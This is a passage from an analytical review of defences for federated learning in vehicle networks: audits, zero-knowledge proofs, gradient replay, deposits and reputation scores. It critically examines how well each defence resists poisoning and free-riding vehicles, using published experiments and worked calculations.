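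Wu et al. checked the formula with 100,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds each. The fleet had 50 vehicles, so a 5% audit rate meant an average of 2.5 checks per round.

| Attackers | Audit rate | Detected | Average round of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, cheating every round | 1% | 63.6% | 42 |
| One, cheating every round | 5% | 99.4% | 19 |
| One, cheating every round | 10% | 99.997% | 10 |
| Five, cheating every round | 5% | 100% | 4 |
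| Five, cheating every third round | 5% | 99.99% | 11 |

The last two rows are less reassuring than they look, because their numbers fit the formula only if "detected" means that the system caught the first of the five attackers. By the same formula, a lone attacker who cheats every third round has an 82.5% chance of being audited. The simulation also counts every audited cheat as caught, so it confirms the arithmetic of random sampling but does not test whether the proof would expose a fabricated update.

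The accuracy tests include no poisoning attack. The table shows results for 50 simulated vehicles, with CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among them. In zkFL, an older system, every round includes proofs.

| System | Accuracy | Training time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 80.45% | 4,682 s | 68.1 GB |
| zkFL | 80.39% | 5,853 s | 68.2 GB |
| Nautilus | 79.12% | 1,876 s | 11.4 GB |

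Full proof checking took 25% longer and left accuracy almost unchanged, as expected, because without attackers the proofs only confirm updates that would have entered the average anyway. Nautilus is faster because it compresses updates and matches the work to each car. Compression also explains most of its lower accuracy. When Wu et al. turned compression off, accuracy rose to 80.24%. An ordinary server could issue the same schedule and save the same amount of time.

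### Replaying a sample of the training

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks the training itself by repeating some of it. Each participant performs one training step per round and submits the resulting gradient. A committee of servers replays a sampled step inside secure multiparty computation, so no server sees the participant's data.

1. Before training starts, the participant publishes a commitment to all its training examples in order, and locks up a deposit.
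2. In each round it trains on the next committed batch, publishes a commitment to its gradient, and sends the gradient to the committee in secret-shared pieces.
3. The committee checks that the pieces match the commitment.
4. Only then does the system choose which steps to audit, so a participant can't behave well just for the audit.
5. For an audited step, the participant also shares the committed batch. The committee repeats the step and compares the two gradients.

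The gradients never match exactly, because ordinary graphics processors and multiparty computation round numbers differently. Su and colleagues found that the rounding differences stay within stable limits, and they measure these limits in advance. They run 100 honest training steps in both environments. For each step $s$, they list the absolute differences between the two gradients and take a range of percentiles, from the 2nd to the 98th. If $Q_s(q)$ is the difference at percentile $q$, the limit is

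$$B_q=\alpha\,\max_s Q_s(q)$$

where $\alpha$ is a safety margin, for example 3 for a small image model. An audited gradient has to stay within the limit at every percentile. It must also pass similar limits on the relative differences and on the largest single difference. Checking the whole range matters because a limit on the largest difference alone would let an attacker shift every weight slightly.

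When the committee audited every tested step, no attack succeeded and the check didn't reject any honest step. The attacks included reusing old gradients, reversing gradients, multiplying them by up to ten, and swapping labels. Su and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of the check and let it search for a change that would pass and still turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. The table gives the attacker's best success rate on a small image model (LeNet) and two language models.

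| Check | LeNet | BERT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| Limit on the gradient's length | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7% |
| OPFL, every step audited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is much stronger evidence than the Nautilus simulation, because the check was tested on real manipulated gradients. In normal use, however, the committee would audit only a small share of steps. At an audit rate of 1%, a single malicious gradient has a 99% chance of going unexamined.

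Su and colleagues also designed OPFL to leave data poisoning to filters like Krum and FLTrust. OPFL caught swapped labels because the attacker trained on labels that differed from the committed ones. An attacker who swaps the labels before committing to them would pass every audit, since the replay would use the same false labels.

They also compared the cost of checking 5,000 gradients from five participants, using a tiny model with 61,700 weights and one example per step.

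| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | 12,190 s |
| Replay of every step | 1,920 s |
| Replay of 10% of steps | 192 s |
| Replay of 1% of steps | 19.5 s |

At an audit rate of 1%, OPFL was 98.6 times faster than replaying every step and 625.5 times faster than the zero-knowledge method. Nearly all of the first speedup comes from checking only a hundredth of the steps. The second comparison is rough because the zero-knowledge figure is extrapolated from another group's work on different hardware. The timings also exclude the work of making commitments and communication, which is often a large part of the overhead of multiparty computation.

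Cars would add difficulties. When Su and colleagues calibrated the limits for BERT on 20 steps, the check rejected up to 32% of honest steps. With 100 steps it rejected none, even on a second type of graphics card, but a fleet contains many types of chips and software versions. A car also records new data as it drives, so it would have to keep publishing new commitments.

### Proving a condition on the data

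A server can't test data it never sees, so a proof about the data provides a check that an ordinary filter can't. In the basic version of PoCoFL, a participant proves that its trained model's error on its committed data is below an agreed limit. It also proves how many examples it committed to, which stops a car from simply lying about $n_k$. But a car could still inflate the count by copying its examples.

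George and colleagues tested the error limit with 100 participants training models to read handwritten digits. In two of the 100 rounds, 20 participants replaced their models with one that always answered "0". Final accuracy was 49.4% with the limit and 33.1% without it. The test generated no proofs, so the gain comes from the limit itself. A proof would let a server enforce the limit on private data. The attackers in the test did not adapt to the limit. An attacker could stay within it by committing only to pictures of zeros, on which a model that always answers "0" makes no mistakes.

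Nijsse and colleagues tested whether a harder condition could stop an attacker who adapts. Their system is for water-treatment plants that jointly train a detector for cyberattacks. A malicious plant records attack data as normal operation, which teaches the detector to ignore those attacks. Water obeys physical laws, so false records may contradict themselves. A running pump should produce flow, and the level in a tank should change according to

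$$\Delta L=\sum_j a_jF_j+c$$

where $\Delta L$ is the change in level, the $F_j$ are the measured flows, and the system learns $a_j$ and $c$ from clean records. A plant may take part only if no more than 1% of the rows in its training data break any such rule.

The check passed honest data in all 25 cases across three test systems. On the main system, a small working treatment plant called SWaT, it rejected every crudely fabricated batch, including several kinds that the median and plain averaging had accepted in full. It had no effect on attackers who trained on honest data and then altered the update, so a filter is still needed.

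The adaptive attacker knew all the rules and changed its poisoned data just enough to satisfy them. With nine rules, 38 of 60 adapted batches (63%) passed, compared with 51 of 60 (85%) with five rules. On a simulated city water network, all six adapted batches passed.

With three malicious plants among ten, replayed attack data reduced detection of the targeted attacks by 11.7 percentage points under plain averaging. Across five aggregation rules, the nine-rule check removed 78% of the damage (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). About 55% of the damage disappeared because the attacker had to adapt its data to obey the rules, which weakened the poison. Rejected batches accounted for the rest of the reduction.

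These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Nijsse and colleagues increased the number of rules from five to nine after the first five missed a major attack, and the ten "plants" were ten segments of one plant's records. Even so, the experiment shows that requiring data to meet a condition can make poisoning less effective, although an attacker who knows the condition can still take part.

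In the zero-knowledge version, a plant commits to 1,024 rows, the server picks 32 at random, and the plant proves that at most one of them breaks a rule. This check catches 99.8% of attack data that hasn't been adapted to evade it. Its more basic weakness is that the proof isn't tied to the update, so a plant can commit to honest data, pass, and train on something else. OPFL fixes this for the steps it audits, and a system could combine the two methods.

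Driving data also follows physical rules that a check could use. A car's reported position should change in line with its speed, so a message that suddenly places the car at map point (0, 0) would fail the check. Label flipping on camera images would pass, because no physical law links a picture of standing water to its label.

### Which proofs could a car afford?

In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), each participant proves its model's results on a private set of test examples. With one fairly small model, proving the results takes about 4.4 seconds per example on a graphics processor.

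| What the participant proves | Time per proof | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| It took part (İşler and colleagues) | 0.06 s | Prototype |
| It used the assigned settings (Wu et al.) | 3–5 s | Vehicle chip, by their account |
| Its data obeys physical rules (Nijsse and colleagues) | 12 s | Apple M3 Pro, 3.8 GB of memory |
| Its model's results on ten examples (*ZK-HybridFL*) | 44 s | Graphics processor |
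| Its model's error on four small pictures is low (George and colleagues) | 80 s | Server with 32 virtual processors |

The proofs that need the least computation also establish the least about how a vehicle trained. A car with 20 seconds of radio contact could complete hashes, signatures and probably the Nautilus proof. In a test with ten vehicles, a Nautilus round took 9.9 seconds, which would leave time for a five-second proof. But the only test hardware Wu et al. list is a data-centre graphics processor, and the slower ledger confirmations described earlier would use up the remaining time. Nautilus also penalises any vehicle that fails to deliver a proof, with no stated exception for an honest car that has driven out of range.

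The 12-second proof would leave eight seconds for everything else, but only if the car's computer were as fast as a good laptop and had enough free memory while the car was moving. Proofs that take a minute or more on a server would take too long on a moving car. Replay moves the heavy computation to the committee, but the car still has to upload its gradient in pieces and, when audited, its training data.

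A parked car on a charger has hours to spare and could send its proof later. The aggregator would then have to either hold the update back while the global model keeps changing or accept it before the proof arrives. Accepting it early is a reasonable risk with free-riders, whose harm builds up slowly, but not with backdoors.

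## Can rewards and penalties keep vehicles honest?

An audit can still discourage cheating even if it happens after an update has entered the model. Designers try to encourage honesty by rewarding contributions, holding deposits that cheats lose, and scoring vehicles on past behaviour. A ledger can handle the money and the records but can't identify cheats, so all these schemes depend on a filter or an audit to do that.

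### Paying for data

Ayaz, Sheng and colleagues describe a payment scheme in *A Blockchain based Federated Learning for Message Dissemination in Vehicular Networks*. Vehicles train a model that chooses which vehicle should relay an emergency message. The vehicle that sends the message pays each relay, which then pays every vehicle that trained the model, in proportion to how much data that vehicle used. Smart contracts make these payments in the ledger's own currency.

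Suppose $N_{RLY}$ relays each pay $I$ per training example, and training on $s$ examples costs a vehicle $a s^2$. The vehicle's profit is

$$U = N_{RLY}\,I\,s - a s^2,$$

which is highest at

$$s^* = \frac{N_{RLY}\,I}{2a}.$$

With four relays, a rate of 0.5 credits and $a = 0.001$, the best choice is 1,000 examples. The vehicle collects 2,000 credits, spends 1,000 and keeps 1,000. With 500 or 1,500 examples, it would keep 750.

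This works only if the relays know $s$. Ayaz and colleagues assume they do, because everyone can read a public ledger, but the ledger may only show the number the vehicle claimed. A vehicle that trains on 100 examples and claims 1,000 still collects 2,000 credits but spends only 10, so lying almost doubles its profit. Paying by size also ignores quality, so a thousand mislabelled examples earn as much as a thousand good ones unless the system's anomaly check rejects the update.

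The relays' side of the calculation has a different problem. The sender pays each relay $\beta\log(1+I)$, where $\beta$ is a fixed compensation, so a relay's profit is

$$\beta\log(1+I) - I\sum_i s_i.$$

Ayaz and colleagues hold the data sizes fixed and find that the best rate is $I = \beta/\sum_i s_i - 1$. If ten vehicles train on 1,000 examples each and $\beta = 15{,}000$, the rate is 0.5 and each relay keeps 1,082 credits.

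But the vehicles choose their data sizes in response to the rate. At a rate of $I$, each vehicle in this example trains on $2{,}000\,I$ examples, so a relay pays the ten of them $20{,}000\,I^2$. If the relays all pay the same rate and allow for this response, their best rate is about 0.29. Each relay's profit would rise to 2,138 credits, but each vehicle would cut its training to 581 examples, giving the model 42% less data than the published formula predicts. The paper calls its solution a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side moves first and anticipates the other's response, but its calculation leaves that response out.

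The sender pays everyone and receives nothing in this game, so a purely selfish driver wouldn't report the accident.

### Paying for improvement

*AuditFL* (2026) suggests basing each vehicle's reward on how much its update improves the previous global model. The coordinator measures the improvement on its own test data, then multiplies it by the vehicle's data size, up to a cap that limits the gain from exaggerating that size. But an update trained on snow data earns nothing if the test data contains no snow, and a free-rider that resubmits the last change to the global model may earn something.

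Scoring each update alone also overpays duplicates. Suppose two cars have the same dry-road pictures and a third has snow pictures. Either dry-road update raises accuracy by 60 points, after which the other adds nothing, and the snow update adds 20. Scored separately, the cars earn 60, 60 and 20. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain, averages what each car adds over every possible order of joining. It gives the cars 30, 30 and 20, which is fairer, but a dry-road car that registers twice raises its combined share from 30 to 40.

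Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since 20 vehicles can form more than a million groups. In *Federated Learning and Reputation-Based Node Selection Scheme for Internet of Vehicles*, Su, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adjust the values for reputation and training time, and move the calculation to a second ledger. A central server holds the rewards until training ends and cancels them if it detects malicious behaviour, so the vehicles still have to trust the server to detect it correctly.

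### How large must a deposit be?

Suppose cheating saves a vehicle $c$ per round, the system audits each update with probability $p$, and a vehicle caught cheating loses a deposit $D$. Cheating gains $c$ and costs $pD$ on average, so it doesn't pay if

$$D > \frac{c}{p}.$$

Wu et al. audit 5% of updates, and their penalties include losing a deposit. At that audit rate, the deposit must exceed $20c$.

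Short visits don't change this result, as long as the deposit stays locked until the last audit is over. A vehicle that cheats for up to five rounds has a 22.6% chance of losing its deposit, so with a deposit of $20c$, its expected loss is $4.52c$. It cheats for 4.52 rounds on average before it leaves or gets caught, so its expected saving is also $4.52c$.

The deposit could be tiny. If training draws 100 watts for 20 seconds and electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, $c$ is about 0.017 cents, and the deposit only has to exceed a third of a cent.

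Rewards raise it, however. A car with no data has little reason to join unless someone pays it. Suppose each accepted update earns $v$, and a vehicle caught cheating loses both that payment and its deposit. A car that fabricates its updates then earns $(1-p)v - pD$ per round on average, so the deposit must satisfy

$$D > \frac{1-p}{p}\,v,$$

or 19 times the payment at a 5% audit rate. Generous rewards attract the free-riders that the deposit then has to deter.

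All this assumes that the audit can detect cheating. A free-rider that passes Wu et al.'s audit with an invented update keeps its deposit, however large. *AuditFL* refunds the deposit for any retrievable, correctly formatted update, even if the update earns no reward. This rule discourages vehicles from reserving places they don't use, but not from fabricating updates.

A ledger does help with custody, because a smart contract can hold the deposits so that the operator can't keep them. *SettleFL* (2026) also includes penalties for an aggregator that commits to incorrect results and for participants that make false challenges. An operator that held all the money would be hard to trust to fine itself, although an independent escrow company could also hold the deposits and collect the fines.

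### Driving away and false accusations

Honest vehicles can fail audits too. Let $\pi_c$ be the chance that an audited cheat loses its deposit, and $\pi_h$ the chance that an audited honest vehicle does. The deposit must then satisfy

$$D > \frac{c}{p\,(\pi_c-\pi_h)}.$$

If the audit catches 90% of cheats and wrongly fails 10% of honest vehicles, a 5% audit rate requires a deposit of more than $25c$. An honest vehicle would lose the deposit about once every 200 rounds, an average cost of $0.125c$ per round, which the rewards would have to cover. More frequent audits allow a smaller deposit, but honest vehicles then lose it more often, so the average cost stays the same.

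A car that drives out of range before answering an audit looks like a cheat that refuses to answer. If the contract penalizes missing answers, honest drivers will lose money because of poor radio coverage, but without that penalty, cheats will not answer.

Some systems compromise with smaller penalties. *Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (2025) lets participants keep part of their proceeds after minor violations such as timeouts. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) takes 30% of a stake for an invalid proof, but 10% for a failure to respond that stops the round from finishing. If an audit used those rates, a cheating car would simply not respond and lose only 10%. That 10% would have to exceed $20c$, so the full deposit would have to exceed $200c$. It may be better to let a car answer later through any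 roadside unit and keep its deposit locked until it does.

*Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026) reduces false accusations by taking part of a stake only after several failures within a set number of rounds. If the check wrongly fails an honest vehicle in 10% of rounds, at random, the vehicle has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten rounds but only a 7% chance of failing three or more times. A three-failure rule would protect most honest vehicles from these random errors. It wouldn't protect the car with snow data, whose updates look unusual every time, and a poisoner could fail twice without being fined.

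### Two reputation schemes for vehicles

A reputation score carries evidence from one round to the next. HaghighiFard and Coleri (2025), in *Secure Cluster-Based Hierarchical Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, give each vehicle the score

$$R = A + F - N$$

where $A$ is the average accuracy of its past models on test data, $F$ is the share of past rounds in which the system accepted its update, and $N$ is the share in which the system flagged it. The three parts have equal weight. In each round the system selects the 75% of vehicles with the highest scores, and gives higher-scoring vehicles more influence on the average. If an update has an unusual size, the system blocks its sender for five rounds.

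In the simulation, 25 or 50 moving vehicles learned to read handwritten digits. A fifth of them sent noisy updates, reversed updates or both in every round. Accuracy stayed within about three percentage points of the 95% reached without an attack. With 25 vehicles and both attacks, training took 65 rounds with the full system and 70 with similar outlier tests but no reputation. Without an attack, it took 62. Reputation may not explain all of the five-round difference, because the full system also adjusts its thresholds and compares groups of vehicles with one another.

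Liu and Papadimitratos isolated the effect of excluding vehicles. Their server checks each update for label flipping and gives every vehicle a rating that starts at 0.80. A clean update adds 0.05, up to a maximum of 1.00. A first detection subtracts 0.15, a second consecutive one subtracts 0.30, a third 0.45, and so on. A vehicle whose rating reaches zero can't take part again, and the server subtracts an estimate of that vehicle's past influence from the global model.

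The table averages their results over two image models and three road-surface tasks, with 30 malicious vehicles among 100.

| Defence | Attacked class recognised | Attacked class mistaken for target |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 67.2% | 11.2% |
| Detection and exclusion | 79.4% | 5.9% |
| Detection, exclusion and removal of past influence | 84.2% | 3.6% |

Plain averaging recognised 76.3% of these pictures without an attack, so protection against attacks may not explain all of the gain. Still, this is good evidence that tracking past behaviour makes a filter more effective. A trusted server kept all the ratings, without a ledger.

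A ledger could let several operators share such ratings. Cai and colleagues describe systems that use a ledger as an open record and combine the opinions of different task publishers. Sharing ratings could help when a car passes roadside units owned by different companies, but it would also spread a false accusation to all of them.

### Building trust before attacking

Attackers that never pause are probably the easiest for a reputation system to handle, because they never build a good record, although HaghighiFard and Coleri describe them as the worst case. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that an attacker might behave well first and attack later.

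Suppose a vehicle trains honestly for 50 rounds with 95% accuracy, which gives it a score of 1.95 under the formula above. In round 51 it sends a poisoned update, and the system detects this and blocks the vehicle for five rounds. When the block ends, the vehicle's score is still about 1.72. An honest vehicle with equally accurate models but radio contact in only half the rounds scores at most 1.45, so the system would rank it below the vehicle that was just caught. The system sets a stricter limit on sudden changes in update direction for vehicles with very accurate records, but an attacker could change direction gradually.

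The rating system of Liu and Papadimitratos has a similar gap. A vehicle that attacks in every fourth round it joins loses 0.15 from its rating and regains it with three clean updates, so it would never face exclusion, even if the server detected every attack. Detected updates do no harm because the server discards them, but a poisoned update that the server misses enters the model and raises the attacker's rating. Liu and Papadimitratos tested attackers that changed which labels they flipped, but none that varied the timing of their attacks.

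If a system forgets old behaviour faster, a vehicle can't rely on a good record for long, but its bad record also disappears sooner. Su, Cheng and colleagues reduce the weight of an interaction by 63% for each unit of time that passes, so after five units it counts for less than 1% of its original weight.

Any of these scores can be wrong if the detector makes mistakes. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) simulated stealthy backdoor attacks on an existing scheme, AutoDFL, using unevenly divided data. Malicious participants' reputations reached about 0.85, when they should have fallen towards zero.

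### Returning under a new identity

A banned car may also come back as a newcomer. In the scheme of Liu and Papadimitratos, it would start again with a rating of 0.80. It may not need to cheat to return this way, because their pseudonyms link a vehicle's updates only within one training run. The certificate authority could trace and revoke the car's credentials, but the rating alone can't keep it out. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) starts every newcomer at the maximum score.

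Starting newcomers near zero would remove this advantage, but a roadside unit would lose their data, and most passing cars may be new to it. Deposits handle name changes better because a car that returns under a new name has to pay a new deposit. The minimum deposit of $c/p$ therefore still holds, even if the system never links the two names.

### Attackers with something else to gain

Deposits work against selfish vehicles because such a vehicle can gain at most the reward or what it saves by skipping training, and the system's designers know roughly how large both are. A poisoner's gain may come from outside the system. Suppose a backdoor is worth €1,000 to someone who wants to disrupt a competitor's cars. If one accepted update is enough to install it and 5% of updates are audited, the deposit must exceed €20,000 to deter the attack, and every honest driver would have to put down the same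 amount.

*SettleFL* proves that honesty is the best strategy only for players who maximise their payoff from the rewards, penalties and costs in its model. An attacker who has already installed a backdoor may not care about a lost deposit or a ban. If the attacker used malware to take over someone else's car, the owner loses the deposit instead of the attacker.

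## What did the experiment with malicious and selfish vehicles show?

Deposits and bans work only if the system can distinguish bad updates from good ones. Ayaz, Sheng and colleagues tested a way to do this in *A Blockchain based Federated Learning for Message Dissemination in Vehicular Networks* (posted in 2021, published in a journal in 2022), which also proposed the relay payments. In their simulation, half of the vehicles were malicious or selfish, and a smart contract was meant to reject bad models before they went on the ledger.

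### Learning which car should pass on a warning

When a car crashes, it broadcasts a warning, and other cars have to pass it on to drivers beyond its radio range. If every car repeats the warning, the transmissions interfere and some drivers never receive it, so the cars need to choose a good relay. A distant car can carry the warning further, but its radio link may be poor.

An earlier design by the same group, Proof of Quality Factor (PoQF), ranked the candidates with a formula:

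$$Q_i = D_i\cdot F(\text{SINR}_i)$$

Here $D_i$ is vehicle $i$'s distance from the previous sender, and $F(\text{SINR}_i)$ is an estimate of its signal strength relative to interference and noise.

The newer design chooses the relay with help from a neural network that the vehicles train together. In a follow-up study, *Blockchain-Empowered AI for 6G-Enabled Internet of Vehicles*, Ayaz, Sheng and colleagues (2022) list the network's inputs as a vehicle's speed, direction and distance from the previous sender, and the density of traffic. They call the method Proof of Federated Learning because vehicles compete to become the relay much as Bitcoin's computers compete to add a block.

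### What "selfish" means here

The 2021 simulation had 100, 200 or 300 vehicles in an area of 2.5 by 2.5 kilometres, with one roadside unit and a radio range of 250 metres. A quarter of the vehicles were malicious, a quarter were selfish and the rest were honest.

Malicious vehicles submitted deliberately inaccurate models, and selfish ones withheld acknowledgements, the short replies confirming that a message has arrived. The selfish vehicles differed from the free-riders described earlier, which submit untrained updates, so the experiment provides no evidence about catching free-riders.

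When a vehicle doesn't acknowledge a message it received, it distorts the sender's training data. Suppose an honest car sends many messages to neighbours 200 metres away, and 80% arrive. If a quarter of the neighbours never acknowledge anything, the car records a success rate of only 60%. It then trains as instructed but submits a model that underestimates how often messages arrive.

Many honest cars would have this problem. If the vehicles were spread evenly over the square, each would have about three others in range in the smallest fleet and nine in the largest. The chance that none of them is selfish would be 42% with three neighbours and 8% with nine. A moving car also keeps meeting new neighbours.

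A filter that rejects the resulting model therefore rejects an honest vehicle's work. This protects the global model but doesn't identify the selfish vehicle, whose own data may be good. If the system pays only for accepted models or fines vehicles for rejected ones, the honest vehicle goes unpaid or is fined.

### Four versions of the check

The contract looked for outliers with Isolation Forest, the method that isolates unusual points with random cuts. The researchers compared four versions of the system:

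| What the contract checked | Result with half the vehicles adversarial |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Slowest convergence and highest error |
| Each vehicle's training data | Better than the weight check against selfish vehicles |
| Each model's weights | Better than the data check against malicious vehicles |
| Both | Best overall |

This ranking makes sense. A malicious vehicle can submit a clean dataset with weights that weren't trained on it, so the data check finds nothing wrong. An honest vehicle with missing acknowledgements has trained correctly, and its weights may differ little from everyone else's, but its data has visible gaps.

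Even together, the two checks don't establish that the weights came from the submitted data, so an attacker could pair a clean dataset with weights that are only slightly harmful. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the filter this way.

The researchers also write that the model converges until 100 iterations. This probably means that the error of each of the four versions levels off within 100 rounds, but at a different value. More training can't correct false records. In the example above, a model that learns perfectly from the car's data will settle on a success rate of 60%, even though the true rate is 80%.

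### How large was the gain?

In the follow-up study, Ayaz and colleagues used the same kind of contract in a new simulation of 10 to 300 vehicles driving at up to 110 kilometres per hour in a 10-kilometre square. After 100 rounds, the model's mean squared error was 8.3% lower on average with the check than without it. The two versions still differed at round 100, which also supports the second reading of the convergence claim.

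The improvement is modest. Mean squared error squares each mistake, so an 8.3% reduction means the typical mistake shrank by only about 4%. The figure comes from a simulation in which malicious vehicles used false data, so it shouldn't be read as the result of the 2021 test, which had an equal mix of malicious and selfish vehicles.

Lower error doesn't necessarily lead to better relay choices. Suppose messages reach a nearby candidate 90% of the time and a distant one 60% of the time. If a quarter of acknowledgements are missing for both, the recorded rates are 67.5% and 45%. Both estimates are far too low, but their ratio is unchanged, so a rule that weighs reliability against distance could still make the same choice. Relay selection would suffer more if selfish vehicles were concentrated in one place, because good relays there would look unreliable.

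The 2021 paper includes a table of model losses, but those runs had no adversaries and no checks, so they can't show how much of the damage the filter repaired.

### The missing comparison

All four versions of the system used the ledger, including the one without a check. The experiment therefore covers only half of the comparison needed to separate the ledger from the filter:

| | No filter | Isolation Forest |
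|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Tested | Tested |
| Ordinary server | Not tested | Not tested |

The gain in accuracy between the two tested versions shows the effect of the Isolation Forest filter, but it doesn't show whether the ledger contributed. To measure the ledger's effect, the researchers would have had to run the same filter on an ordinary server with the same vehicles and attacks.

There is little reason to expect a server to do worse. Isolation Forest needs only the submitted data or weights and some settings. With the same inputs and random cuts, a model's score is the same on any computer.

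The researchers may have tested the filter as an ordinary program. In the follow-up, they evaluated the learning in Python with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and simulated data collection and ledger updates in separate network software. The vehicles drove for 200 seconds, while the learning ran for 100 rounds. If both had run at the same time, each round would have taken two seconds, which is very short for training, uploading and agreeing on a ledger. The learning therefore probably ran separately, on data from the traffic simulation.

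The missing comparison should be fairly easy to run. The group released its code as *Blockchain-enabled Federated Learning (FL) for Message Dissemination in Vehicular Networks* (2021), a 575 MB archive with a Python simulation of the learning and a simulation of the vehicle network. Another team could replace only the ledger and keep the same vehicles, attacks and filter.

A contract could still help against a dishonest roadside unit, but the experiment didn't test this because all the adversaries were vehicles.

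Running Isolation Forest in a contract also creates a small problem. The filter makes its cuts at random, but every party that runs the contract has to get the same result, so they all need the same random numbers. An attacker who knows those numbers in advance can test different updates until one passes. A server can keep the numbers secret, but a contract would have to generate them after the vehicles had committed to their models.

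### Trusted data and exposed data

Isolation Forest helped even with half the vehicles adversarial, although it works best when bad examples are rare. One reason could be that the contract had a sample of true data from a central authority. This gave the filter a reference that the adversaries couldn't override by their numbers, much like the server's clean dataset in FLTrust.

The system also isn't fully decentralised, because participants have to trust the authority to provide a correct sample and keep it up to date. If the sample comes mostly from open roads, a car that drives among tall buildings may look like an outlier because its messages get lost more often. The filter can't easily tell a lost acknowledgement from a withheld one, so it may reject this car just as other filters reject the car with snow data.

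Another drawback of the data check is that vehicles have to submit their datasets to the contract, although federated learning is usually used to keep that data in the car. Records of speed, direction and nearby traffic are less sensitive than camera images, but they can still reveal something about a journey. If the contract runs on many computers, all of them need access to the records.

Once the contract has the datasets, there is also less reason to exchange models. A server with the same records could discard the suspicious ones and train the model itself. Vehicles then could not tamper with the weights, although they could still falsify their data. Central training would require more computing on the server, but the records are small, with only a few numbers per message.

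Checking only the weights avoids this exposure but worked less well against selfish vehicles. The strongest result in the experiment therefore depends on giving up some of the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

### Did the ledger help more vehicles upload?

The researchers also calculated that, on average, 18 more vehicles could upload their models in a given time with the ledger than without it. In the journal version, they add that this "can potentially lead to a more accurate model in less time".

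The benefit comes from letting vehicles deliver each other's models to the roadside unit. With the ledger, a vehicle adds its model to its own copy as a microblock, and any vehicle it meets receives the entry and can later deliver the model. Without the ledger, a vehicle has to reach the roadside unit itself.

That is a severe restriction in this simulation. If the roadside unit has the same 250-metre range as the vehicles, it covers about 0.2 of the 6.25 square kilometres, or 3%. With vehicles spread evenly, it would have direct contact with only about three of 100 vehicles at any moment. More would come within range over time, but many could easily miss a round.

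The paper's table for this calculation lists densities of 16, 32 and 48 vehicles per square metre, which is impossible. The unit is almost certainly a misprint for vehicles per square kilometre, because dividing the 100, 200 and 300 vehicles by 6.25 square kilometres gives exactly those numbers.

The value of 18 extra uploads depends on how many arrived already. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Scheduling for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications Enhanced Federated Learning*, derived a limit on the error after each round. It includes a term for the randomness of training,

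$$\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{G^2}{B\,U},$$

where $U$ is the number of uploads that arrive and $B$ is the number of examples each vehicle uses. $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve, and $G^2$ limits the variation between examples. Going from 10 uploads to 28 would reduce this term by 64%, but going from 100 to 118 would reduce it by only 15%.

The formula assumes that vehicles are honest and that their data gives the right answer on average. In a fleet like the one in the security test, about nine of the 18 extra uploads would come from malicious or selfish vehicles. Whether the extra uploads improved the model would again depend on the filter.

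### Carrying updates without a ledger

The two versions in the upload comparison differ in the ledger, and only one of them lets other vehicles carry a model to the roadside unit. A fairer test would allow this in both versions.

A simple calculation shows how much carrying alone might achieve. Suppose each vehicle has a 10% chance of reaching the roadside unit during a round, and gives copies of its update to $c$ others with the same independent chance. The update arrives with probability

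$$1-(1-0.1)^{c+1}.$$

About 10 of 100 updates arrive with no carriers, and about 34 arrive when each update has three. The calculation uses an invented 10% figure and assumes that cars move independently, which real cars in the same traffic don't, but it doesn't involve a ledger.

In *Decentralized Federated Learning with Model Caching on Mobile Agents* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues simulated 100 vehicles sharing models without a central server on a map of Manhattan's streets. When two vehicles met, they exchanged their own models and those they had collected from others. Each vehicle kept the most recent models, up to a size limit, and averaged everything it had stored. This method converged quickly and did much better than a version in which vehicles exchanged only their own models.

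The main drawback is that some models are old, and training on outdated models can slow learning. The researchers therefore discarded any model older than a set limit of 10 or 20 rounds. Part of their bound on the error grows in proportion to this age limit. Sending models through a ledger also delays them, so some of the 18 extra uploads may have been less useful than fresh ones.

This system has no roadside unit, since every vehicle does its own averaging. Yan and colleagues' system has one and uses nearby vehicles as relays. A car sends part of its model to these helpers in the first half of a time slot, and in the second half they transmit it together to the roadside unit. Compared with the best existing methods, the system raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 images by 3.18% and cut the average error in predicted vehicle paths by 10.21%. It also chooses which car transmits and how much power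 that car uses, so the improvement can't be attributed to relaying alone.

Neither study tested dishonest carriers, but digital signatures would deal with tampering. A secure version could work as follows:

1. A vehicle signs its update together with the round number, then encrypts it so that only the roadside unit can read it.
2. It gives copies to vehicles that it meets.
3. Any vehicle that reaches the roadside unit uploads the copies it holds.
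4. The roadside unit checks the signatures and discards duplicates and updates that are too old.

A carrier could still throw a copy away. A ledger doesn't prevent this either, because a vehicle can refuse to pass on the ledger's entries. Giving the update to several carriers is a reasonable precaution in both cases. Encryption would also stop carriers from copying the update.

Forks can't occur in this version, and it doesn't need microblocks, because an average comes out the same whatever order the updates arrive in.

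Signed copies should deliver about as many updates as the ledger, given the same encounters and enough time to transfer the files. The ledger may still keep a better record of updates that a dishonest roadside unit ignores, but the upload count doesn't measure this.

### Were emergency messages delivered more reliably?

The 2021 paper also reports that the finished system's delivery rate for warnings was 25% higher than that of the group's earlier voting system and 8.2% higher than that of PoQF. The system also reduced the delay in reaching consensus by 65.2%. Ayaz's doctoral thesis, *Blockchain based secure message dissemination in vehicular networks* (2022), specifies that this reduction was relative to the voting system.

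Much of the time saved probably comes from replacing a vote with a trained model. Vehicles that vote must exchange messages before they agree, while a vehicle with a trained model can assess itself immediately. The voting system and PoQF also use blockchains, so these results don't show that a blockchain improves delivery. A trained model from an ordinary server might save just as much time.

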